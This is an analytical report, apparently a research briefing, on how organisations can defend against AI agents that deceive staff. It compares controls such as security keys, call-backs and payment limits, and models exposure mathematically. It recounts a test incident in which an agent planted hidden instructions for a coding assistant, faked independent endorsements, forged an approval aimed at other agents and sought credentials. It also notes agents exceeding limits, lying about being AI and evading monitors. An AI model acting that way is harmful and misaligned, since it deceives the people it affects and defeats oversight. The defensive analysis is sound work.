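The perfect scores in the last row may overstate how well security keys protect people. Gizmodo reports that keys prevented every type of attempted takeover in the study, but Google doesn't say how many key users the attackers tried to phish. If there were only 30, the true success rate of such attacks could be as high as about 10%. People who use keys may also be more careful than others. Gizmodo adds that, outside the study, Google said nobody had taken over an employee's account since its staff began using keys. But Google also sells keys, and had recently recalled some over a Bluetooth flaw.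 The results are still believable because of how keys work. Codes lack that protection, and the study found a fake page that tested each password immediately and then asked for the code.

The targeted attacks came from groups that charged about $750 to break into one account and kept trying for a month or more. Google estimated in 2019 that only one user in a million faced this level of risk, but an AI agent that does the same work for a few dollars could make many more accounts worth attacking.

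Official guidance is consistent with the field evidence. NIST requires phishing-resistant login at the highest of its three assurance levels, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, urges organisations to adopt it generally.

The protection ends once the employee has logged in. The employee can still pay a false invoice, and malicious software on their computer can misuse the open session. An attacker can also avoid the key if the site accepts a weaker login method when the key is missing.

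### The help desk as a way round the key

People lose keys, so every organisation needs a way to restore access. If people can do this by phoning a help desk, an impostor can bypass the key by making the same call. An impostor rang the help desk at Clorox, although there was no key to bypass in that case. An account that no phisher can enter through the login page is still at risk if one in five impostors' calls persuades a help-desk worker to reset it.

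Strict account recovery is unpopular because many legitimate users fail the checks. In a Google experiment, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when asked for it, and 34% could not recall their secondary email address. A help desk that turned all of them away would stop a lot of honest work. Google still doesn't let someone who fails one kind of check choose a weaker one, according to Help Net Security's *How effective are login challenges at preventing Google account takeovers?*, even though this may lock out a legitimate user until they reach a familiar device or network. Google's programme for people at high risk also adds steps to account recovery.

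An employer can reduce the number of account recoveries by giving each person two security keys, one as a spare. When someone still requests a recovery, the help-desk worker can end the call and ring the employee's number on file, or ask the employee's manager to confirm the request in person. The software should withhold the new login until the worker records that check, so that a sympathetic worker can't skip it. It can also alert the employee's existing devices and restrict the account for a day. These steps are sensible, but they are based on expert judgement rather than trials comparing help desks.

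### Calling back on a known number

Call-back verification means checking a request by contacting the supposed sender through a number or channel already on file. Instead of replying to the request, a clerk finds the number in a contract or staff directory and calls. An open question is best, such as which account the supplier wants the money sent to. Someone asked only "Did you send us new bank details?" may say yes out of politeness or because they think a colleague probably did.

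A cloned voice is much less useful if the clerk checks a request by calling back on a stored number. An agent posing as the finance director can choose the voice, the time and the displayed number when it rings the clerk, but the clerk's return call goes to the real director. To defeat the check, the agent would have to control the director's telephone line, corrupt the stored number or deceive the director too.

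A call-back check is most likely to fail because someone has tampered with the stored phone number. A message asking a customer to update a supplier's number seems harmless, and it could arrive weeks before the request for money. Changes to contact details therefore need the same check, made using the old details. The check also fails if clerks call a number given in the suspicious email, or treat a video meeting arranged by the requester as a call-back, because both come from the source they are supposed to be checking.

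Checking changes of bank details by phone costs little. A firm that handles 200 changes a year and spends ten minutes on each would use about 33 hours, worth roughly $1,160 at the average US wage used earlier. Preventing one loss of $123,000, the average in FBI complaints about business email fraud, would cover more than 100 years of calls. The social difficulty is greater, because a junior employee may have to question an executive who says the matter is urgent. A rule with no exceptions makes this easier, since nobody has to accuse anyone. The control's success rate is unknown, because the evidence consists of frauds that a call exposed too late, as at Arup.

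### Two approvals and one forged document

Many companies have one employee enter a payment and another release it. This protects well against a single dishonest employee or a single stolen account. How much it helps against deception depends on what the two people look at. For a fraudulent request,

$$P(\text{both approve}) = P(A \text{ approves}) \times P(B \text{ approves} \mid A \text{ approves})$$

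Suppose two people, A and B, must both approve a request, and each working alone would approve 20% of forged ones. If their judgements were independent, only 4% of forgeries would get past both. But if B sees the same forged letter plus A's signature, B might approve 90% of what A has already passed. Then 18% get through, almost as many as with A alone. These figures are invented, but real judgements are dependent too, because a convincing forgery tends to convince both readers, and each may check less carefully because the other is also checking.

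The remedy is to give B a different source of evidence from A's. A can compare the invoice with the delivery record while B calls the supplier. This takes longer than a second click on "approve", so companies tend to let the second check become just a click over time.

An AI reviewer may also be manipulated. According to SC World, the agent in AISI's test hid instructions for the developer's AI coding assistant in a report on a second project. If a person and an assistant both read material supplied by the attacker, the person may believe the story and the assistant may follow the hidden instructions.

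### Endorsements from strangers

Open-source projects often treat comments from other users as a second opinion. According to AISI's technical report, the agent used its second account to vouch for its malicious change, then used its first account to publicly thank the second for "the independent verification". It had also left a forged notice, meant for other AI agents, that the change had been approved and was waiting to be merged.

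An unknown account's endorsement may count against a change. Suppose strangers praise one in three honest changes, while a deceptive agent arranges praise for every malicious one. Praise is then three times as common on malicious changes, so if one change in 1,000 is malicious, seeing praise raises the chance that a change is malicious to about three in 1,000. That is still small, but the agent intended the praise to make the change look safer. If one agent can open ten accounts, ten endorsements add little more evidence than one.

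A project can count only approvals from reviewers it named in advance, and have its software refuse any change without one. Those reviewers also need phishing-resistant logins, because the agent tried to steal credentials that would have let it accept the change itself. A named reviewer may still have bad intentions, as Jia Tan's promotion at XZ Utils showed, so reviewers also need evidence from a source other than the contributor. Demir got some by testing the code in an isolated environment, with Claude helping to evaluate it. The isolation mattered because the agent briefly had access to that environment during the test. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than on a reliable technical barrier.

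### Delays, limits and narrow access

A payment delay holds the first transfer to a new account for a few days. The company should use that time to notify the supplier through its old contact details and let it object, because the delay doesn't prevent fraud by itself. Stopping a payment before it leaves the bank is also easier than recovering it afterwards. However, the delay hurts honest suppliers who need to be paid quickly, and if the company makes exceptions for urgent cases, an agent can claim that its request is urgent.

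A daily limit on payments to new accounts restricts losses even if nobody becomes suspicious. If the limit is $L$ and the company discovers the fraud after $t$ days, it loses at most $L \times t$. The limit must apply to all new accounts together. Arup's money went to five accounts, so a cap of $2 million per account would still have allowed $10 million to leave. A combined cap of $2 million a week would have kept the first week's loss to $2 million. An agent can stay under a limit and continue for months, but the deception must then go unnoticed through many more invoices and audits.

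Restricting access to systems limits the damage a deception can do, just as payment limits do for money. An administrator lists what each job requires, removes all other access and grants unusual rights only for as long as a task needs them, so a stolen password opens less. Czybik and colleagues recommend this, along with dividing networks into separate segments and requiring a second login step for critical services. They consider technical controls more reliable than awareness, but this is expert judgement because their experiment measured nothing after the click.

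Narrow access can take a lot of work to introduce late. In spring 2026 Anthropic cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, as part of a wider security effort. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Only part of that effort concerned access rights, and a small company would need to do far less. Narrow access also can't remove the rights a gatekeeper needs. Somebody must be able to pay suppliers, and an agent will look for that person.

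### Checking who somebody is

Identity proofing establishes that a new employee or account holder is who they claim to be. In a typical remote check, the applicant photographs an identity document, software or a trained examiner looks for signs of forgery, and the applicant then appears on camera for comparison with the photo on the document. The employer may also confirm that the applicant controls the address or telephone number on record.

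North Korea's remote workers have passed employers' identity checks with stolen identities and the help of local accomplices. This is much harder if the employer meets the recruit once in person and hands over the laptop and security key at that meeting. Doing so also ties later logins to the person who attended. An AI agent would have to recruit somebody to attend and keep that person's cooperation, which creates another potential witness to the deception.

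Requiring applicants to attend in person excludes some honest people and adds travel costs. Employers could reserve it for jobs with access to payments, customer data or software releases. Banks face a similar choice about how strictly to check account holders, and stricter checks would make it harder for an agent to receive stolen money. But a person who opens an account under their own name and then lends it to a fraudster will pass any identity check, because these checks don't reveal what the person intends to do with the account.

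### A change of bank details

Suppose an AI agent learns from public records that a council buys school desks from a small joinery firm. Posing as the firm's bookkeeper, it emails the council's payments clerk a letter with new bank details and asks for the next payment of £48,000 to go there. The agent might use an address one letter different from the firm's. The case is harder for the council if the agent has taken over the bookkeeper's real mailbox. The clerk believes the request in both cases.

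| Control at the council | Imitated address | Real mailbox taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | no effect | no effect |
| Call-back to the number in the contract | stops it | stops it |
| Second approver who reads the same email | may spot the address | almost no effect |
| Second approver who makes the call-back | stops it | stops it |
| Five-day delay with a notice to the firm | stops it if the firm reads the notice | fails if the notice goes only to that mailbox |
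| £5,000 limit on payments to a new account until the firm confirms receipt | cuts the loss to £5,000 | cuts the loss to £5,000 if the firm confirms by telephone |
| Clerk cannot edit supplier records | passes the decision to a colleague | passes the decision to a colleague |
| Bank compares the account name with the firm's | stops it unless the name is similar or the clerk accepts an excuse | same |

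Phishing-resistant login does not protect the council, because nobody there logs in to a false site. It could have helped the joinery firm by making the mailbox harder to take over. Restricting the clerk's rights helps only if the colleague who edits the records checks independently.

The call-back is the only measure that stops both versions on its own, provided that the number is genuine and the firm's staff know which account they use. The £5,000 limit is a useful backup. If the clerk forgets to call, the real firm will soon ask where its money is, and the council will still have £43,000.

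### Restricting the agent

Operators can also limit what an agent can do to people. After its July incident, AISI announced tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests, and extra checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests in the meantime. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that all three changes were in place and that most testing could resume, though more security work remained. Later that month, Anthropic confirmed that open internet access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

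Cutting the connection is the most dependable of these measures, because an agent can't deceive people it can't contact, but it makes tests less realistic. AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. Its new controls are meant to allow selected connections and block the rest. A company can similarly let its purchasing agent write freely to existing suppliers but require approval for messages to anyone else. The approver could still be misled, as the users in Li's experiment were.

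Live monitoring aims to stop a harmful action before it takes effect. Anthropic built a classifier for its own tests that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. By contrast, AISI's alarm sounded on 28 July, three days after unsanctioned activity began.

A monitor can be deceived in much the same way as a second approver. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A monitor needs its own statement of what the agent may do so that it can check the agent's actions against it. Anthropic now asks outside testers to give their monitors this information.

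In the office experiments, agents overstepped more when the approved way to complete a task was blocked. Testers can check before a run that the approved way works, but businesses often can't, because real tasks fail for unforeseen reasons. Businesses therefore need to give the agent an acceptable way to stop and report that it is stuck.

### Telling agents whom they may contact

After its incident, AISI suggested that prompts explicitly discouraging agents from deceiving real people could help prevent a repeat, SC World reports. With almost no effort, an operator can list the people an agent may contact, require it to identify itself honestly, and tell it to ask before contacting anyone else.

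The direct prohibition described earlier greatly reduced attacks, but Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 simulated trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues placed the prohibition in a summary of the agent's earlier work, whereas operators normally put such limits in the original instructions. An agent might follow the prohibition more reliably if it were in those instructions, but the experiment didn't test that.

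Anthropic advises testers to word limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If the agent finds that such a claim is false, it may conclude that the rest of the environment is fictional or that the limit no longer applies, whereas an instruction stays valid whatever the agent discovers.

### Rules that require disclosure

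Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers (companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market) to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) apply this to agents that make bookings, handle correspondence, negotiate or buy things. An agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If a provider can't predict whether an agent will interact with people, it must build and instruct the agent to identify itself whenever such interaction is reasonably likely.

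According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, people must know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. National authorities do most of the enforcement. The only grace period, which ended on 2 December, was for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) likewise notes that the Digital Omnibus, the EU's amending law, deferred only certain duties.

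Knowing who an agent is acting for helps a gatekeeper more than knowing that it is an AI. A clerk who learns that an agent is acting for the joinery firm can ring the firm to check. Knowing only that the caller is a machine may change little, since many of the secretaries in the ViKing study apparently suspected this and disclosed the secret anyway.

The rules leave gaps even when everyone obeys them. Article 50's rule on interaction requires no notice for an email that an AI model drafts and a person properly reviews and sends. Source code is exempt from marking, so a malicious software change would carry no mark. Systems used solely for scientific research are also exempt, so researchers can study whether people can recognise an AI voice.

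A larger weakness is that disclosure depends on the agent's honesty. GPT-4 lied to the TaskRabbit worker about being an AI, and a criminal can instruct a model to do the same. The law gives legitimate providers a strong reason to train and test for disclosure, and in June AISI published RealityTest, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked. But a gatekeeper should never treat the absence of a notice as evidence that the sender is human.

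### How strong the evidence is

The table ranks the controls by how well evidence supports them, not by how much they would help in a given case. The order below the third row is a judgement based on how directly each control's effect follows from how it works.

| Control | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Phishing-resistant login | year-long field study and a well-understood mechanism | field data |
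| 2. Codes and prompts at login | same study, with weaker results | field data |
| 3. Explicit instructions to agents | 25 simulated reruns of one incident | simulation |
| 4. Restricted internet access for agents | mechanism | expert judgement |
| 5. Payment limits | arithmetic, if software enforces them | expert judgement |
| 6. Call-back verification | fraud cases and reasoning | expert judgement |
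| 7. Narrow access rights | security researchers' recommendations | expert judgement |
| 8. Live monitoring of agents | in use, with a known blind spot | expert judgement |
| 9. Payment delays | reasoning; depends on someone checking | expert judgement |
| 10. Two approvals | reasoning; weak if the evidence is shared | expert judgement |
| 11. Identity proofing | fraud cases in which remote checks failed | expert judgement |
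| 12. Disclosure rules | in force for four months, with no results yet | expert judgement |

The call-back ranks only sixth for strength of evidence, but it would have protected the council, and the best-supported control would not have. The evidence differs partly because of who keeps records. Google's systems log every suspicious login, including those they block, so its researchers could calculate a success rate. When a clerk rings a supplier and learns that the new bank details are false, the company deletes the email and usually tells nobody outside.

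## Estimating how exposed an organisation is

Nobody publishes the rate at which AI agents deceive companies' staff, so a company that wants to know its own exposure has to build an estimate from smaller quantities. Researchers have measured some of these, and the company can measure others itself. The expected number of harmful successes in a year is

$$E = \lambda \, S \, (1 - d)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of campaigns that agents direct at the company's staff in a year, and $S$ is the chance that one campaign gets the agent something it can use. Staff undo a share $d$ of those successes in time, for instance by resetting a stolen password before the agent logs in. The chance $S$ depends on how many gatekeepers the agent reaches, how many comply, whether what they hand over works, and whether somebody reports the attempt.

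Suppose an agent wants a working login, and any of 20 employees could supply one. The worked example uses these inputs.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People the agent approaches | 20 | assumed |
| Click rate, generic email | 3.9% | measured at Braunschweig |
| Click rate, AI-personalised email | 10% | measured at Braunschweig |
| Clickers who give their credentials | 30% | assumed |
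| Stolen credentials that a login control makes useless | 95% | assumed |
| Recipients who report the message | 10% | assumed, close to a measured 9.4% |
| Successes that staff undo in time | 50% | assumed |

### One success among twenty people

If each person has the same chance $p$ of complying and nobody affects anybody else, the chance that all $n$ people refuse is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

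$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The chance that at least one of 20 people clicks is about 55% with a 3.9% click rate and about 88% with a 10% rate. Personalisation multiplies one person's chance of clicking by about two and a half but raises the group's chance much less, because a group of 20 was already likely to include somebody who would click.

The result is sensitive to small changes in a low click rate. Czybik and colleagues report that two ordinary training emails at the same university in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%. At those rates, the chance that at least one of 20 people clicks would be 66% and 77%, so the choice of template and audience can matter nearly as much as personalisation.

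### From a click to a working login

If 30% of the people who click on a personalised email then give their credentials, $p$ falls from 10% to 3%, and the chance of at least one success among 20 people falls from 88% to about 46%. The 30% is a guess. Lain and colleagues found that 73% of clicks led to a dangerous step, which would raise the chance to about 78%.

A login control reduces $p$ again. If it makes 95% of stolen credentials useless, $p$ falls to 0.15% and the agent's chance of success to about 3%. The 95% is also assumed, and the true share depends on the control. In Google's study, text-message codes stopped 76% of targeted attacks, which would leave the agent a chance of about 13%, and prompts on the user's phone stopped 90%, which would leave about 6%.

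### When somebody reports the attempt

Now suppose that the agent approaches people one at a time and that the first report ends the campaign. Each person does one of three things: gives the agent a working login (with probability $p$), reports it (with probability $r$) or does neither. If a person does neither, the agent moves on to the next and its prospects are the same as before. So its chance of success, $S$, satisfies

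$$S = p + (1 - p - r)\,S, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad S = \frac{p}{p + r}$$

With $p$ at 3% and $r$ at 10%, the agent succeeds before anyone reports it about 23% of the time. That assumes it never runs out of people. If it stops after 20, the chance is

$$S = \frac{p}{p+r}\left[1 - (1-p-r)^n\right]$$

or about 22%. Reporting therefore cuts the agent's chance by about half, from 46%, even though nine people in ten never report anything. Adding the login control brings it down to about 1%.

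Both formulas assume that a report takes effect at once. In practice somebody has to read it, judge it and warn the others, which took too long at Twitter in 2020. An agent that writes to all 20 people in the same minute also gives a report less time to work. For such an agent the chance is between 22% and 46%, depending on how quickly the company reacts and its staff read their email.

### Where independence fails

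The formula for $n$ people treats each person as a separate chance, but colleagues share procedures, and a faulty procedure can expose all of them. Suppose 3% of companies have a help desk that resets a password for any caller, and the other 97% stop every impostor (these figures are invented). An agent that calls one worker at a randomly chosen company succeeds 3% of the time, the same $p$ as in the example. If it calls 20 workers at that company, it still succeeds 3% of the time, not the 46% the formula gives, because they all follow the same procedure. At a company with the faulty procedure, the first call works every time. The 3% average can't show whether a particular company has the faulty procedure, but a single authorised test call would.

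How persuasive a message is also affects everyone who receives it, and click rates at UC San Diego Health varied widely between test emails. Suppose half of an agent's pretexts deceive 20% of people and the other half deceive nobody. The average is 10%, for which the formula gives an 88% chance of deceiving at least one of 20 people. But half the campaigns use a pretext that deceives nobody, so the true chance is about 49%. An agent that notices the failure and switches to a new pretext would recover some of the difference.

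Repeated attempts on the same staff are not independent either. In the experiment by Lain and colleagues, each participant got eight test emails, and participants clicked on 5.67% of them. If every participant had been equally likely to click each time, about 37% would have clicked at least once and about 1,050 people at least twice. The actual figures were 32% and 1,448 people. Part of this clustering arose because only some participants saw warnings, but some people are probably also easier to deceive than others. An agent that keeps trying the same office therefore deceives fewer new people than the formula predicts, but those it has already deceived remain good targets.

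Warnings create dependence in the other direction. If the IT department sends out a notice describing the pretext, $p$ falls for everybody who reads it, and the agent may have to start again with a different story.

### Which input moves the result most

The table below starts from the 22% case (20 people, personalised emails, reporting and no login control) and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range tried | Agent's chance of success | Basis for the range |
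|---|---|---|---|
| People approached | 5 to 100 | 12% to 23% | assumed |
| Click rate | 3.9% to 24.2% | 9% to 41% | generic emails and the human expert's emails at Braunschweig |
| Clickers who give credentials | 10% to 73% | 8% to 41% | assumed; measured by Lain and colleagues |
| Recipients who report | 25% to none | 11% to 46% | top of the range that Lain and colleagues estimated; no reporting at all |
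| Credentials the login control stops | 95% to none | 1% to 22% | assumed |

The login control lowers the agent's chance by far the most because a company can realistically change the share of credentials that still work much more than it can change the other inputs. The control can cut that share to a twentieth. The click rate, the share of clickers who give credentials and the share of credentials that still work are multiplied together, so halving any one of them lowers the agent's chance from 22% to about 12%. Doubling the reporting rate lowers it to 13%. Embedded training at UC San Diego Health lowered click rates by 1.7 percentage points, which here would reduce the agent's chance from 22% to 19%.

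If staff report attempts, the number of people an agent can approach has little effect on its chance of success. After approaching about 20 people, the agent has usually either succeeded or been reported, so a company of 5,000 is hardly easier to deceive than one of 50, provided that a report stops the campaign. Without reporting, an agent that approached 100 people would succeed about 95% of the time.

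The 1% in the last row covers only one route into the organisation. If the agent could also ring a help desk that believes one impostor in five (another assumed figure), its overall chance of getting in would be about 21%, and a better login control would hardly change that. An estimate therefore needs a separate calculation for each route, and the least protected route will usually account for most of the total.

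The number of campaigns affects the yearly estimate more than any other input because it is the least certain. If staff undo half of the agent's successes in time, the 22% falls to about 11% per campaign. The yearly chance of harm is then about 1% with one campaign every ten years, and about 68% with ten independent campaigns a year. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for an ordinary company.

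### How often agents attempt deception

The only count of agents acting against real people in a sizeable test comes from the July 2026 incident at Britain's AI Security Institute. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs (8%), but that rate would be badly misleading if applied to ordinary use.

The test used a hacking task and permissive settings, which are very different from the working conditions of an agent that pays invoices. AISI writes that it "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in different contexts".

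The 8% also includes unsanctioned actions other than attempts to deceive people, so it doesn't measure the risk of manipulation. Published accounts describe attempts to deceive people in at least two runs, or 1.6% of the total. With so few cases, the true rate even under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 6%. Models also differed widely. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, while the other five models took none in 44 runs. As a rule of thumb, when $N$ independent trials produce no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/N$, which is about 7% for those five models together.

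The trials were not independent, either. The 19 actions AISI catalogued came mostly from one agent's sustained effort, so they are closer to one long event than to 19 separate ones. Agents in separate runs also shared credentials through GitHub, so a later run did not always test what an agent would do unaided. AISI is also auditing its earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, so the number of known cases could change.

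Finally, a rate per run has no obvious equivalent in an office. In the worst run, the agent worked on one very hard problem for 34.5 hours. A purchasing agent might complete hundreds of short tasks in that time and have no reason to deceive anyone in nearly all of them. It would be better to count the tasks in which the approved route fails, since agents in the office experiments overstepped mostly after that happened. But those experiments included nobody the agents could deceive, so their rates don't measure how often a failed route leads to deception.

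A company can estimate an upper limit on how often its own agents try to deceive people. If it reads the records of 3,000 tasks and finds no deception, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. At an assumed 100,000 tasks a year, that could still mean up to 100 attempts. If the reviewers would recognise only half of all deceptions, the upper limit doubles. The sample also has to include enough tasks in which the agent got stuck, because reviewing 3,000 easy successes would reveal little about what it does when someone refuses a request.

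For agents run by other people, the company has to estimate its exposure from what its staff report. If staff report 10% of simulated phishing emails and 50 real ones over a year, then roughly 500 real ones probably arrived. This method tends to undercount the most convincing messages, because people are less likely to report them. It also doesn't separate messages sent by autonomous agents from those sent by criminals, but that matters little for planning because the same defences have to stop both.

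### How published models compare

Several researchers have built similar estimates of what AI adds to phishing. The closest in structure is by Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, who use the same formula for at least one success among $N$ messages and multiply it by the chance that neither a person nor a filter flags any of them:

$$\left[1 - (1 - P_{\text{click}})^N\right] \times (1 - P_{\text{alert}})^N$$

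This test is stricter than the one used above because a campaign fails if anybody ever reports it, even after the agent has a password. With the inputs of the worked example, their formula gives a campaign against 20 people a 5.5% chance of success, compared with 22% under the earlier test. Which test is more realistic depends on what the agent needs, because a late report can still lead the company to cancel a stolen password but cannot recover a file that the agent has already copied.

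Their version also means that sending more messages eventually lowers the attacker's chance of succeeding undetected. With assumed rates of 3% for clicks, 1.5% for human reports and 1% for automatic detection, that chance peaks at 28% with 26 messages. They represent AI that writes as well as a human spear phisher by a 30% click rate and fewer reports, which raises the peak to 84% with nine messages. Adding a filter that catches a quarter of messages lowers the peak back to 28%, with two messages.

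Lohn and Jackson say they care more about how the inputs interact than about their exact values, and the human reporting rate shows why. Lain and colleagues measured a rate of 9.4%, about six times the 1.5% that Lohn and Jackson assumed. Using the measured rate in the first case lowers the peak from 28% to about 9%.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate expected yearly losses by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage. To get the chance of success, they multiply the probabilities that each step of the attack works, given that the previous step did. Of their nine scenarios, AI models available in late 2025 worsened the simplest by the largest factor. In that scenario, an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 uses phishing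 to get into a small company's mailbox and changes the bank details on a genuine invoice.

That ranking is only suggestive, because the numbers behind it are uncertain. For this scenario, the estimates of how much AI helps came from an AI model playing five different cybersecurity experts. The simulated experts based their answers on how well AI does at hacking tests, because the researchers had no suitable benchmark for social engineering. In the one scenario that human experts also assessed, they predicted much larger increases in risk than the simulated experts did. The risk model also leaves out any response by defenders, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

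They also explain why autonomous deception is so hard to include in an estimate. For an existing crime, an analyst can start from the number of known attacks and estimate how much AI adds. For an attack that does not yet happen, the number of attackers and attempts starts at zero, and any percentage increase on zero is still zero. The analyst has to choose an absolute number instead, with almost nothing to base it on.

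The models also stop at different points in the chain, so their results cannot be compared directly.

| Model | What it calculates | Frequency of attempts | Effect of a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example above | chance of a working login, then yearly successes | assumed | ends the campaign |
| Lohn and Jackson | chance of a success that nobody reports | left out | cancels any success |
| Heiding and colleagues | profit per email or per hour | left out | left out |
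| Murray and colleagues | expected yearly losses | estimated | no separate term |

Heiding and colleagues' calculation, described earlier, also assumes that the chance of success doesn't depend on the size of the payoff. That may not hold inside a company, where the people who can release the largest payments may be the most cautious or the most heavily targeted.

Two other papers do not estimate how likely people are to be deceived. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts estimated the chance that an attacker succeeds with malware, assuming the spear phishing before it had already worked. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) sketches a network of linked probabilities for phishing, with entries for the AI's command of language and the company's email filter, but the network ends when an employee opens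 the email, before any click. The same paper concludes that there is no standard method yet for turning AI test results into probabilities, and warns that security companies' reports may overstate phishing because the companies sell protection against it.
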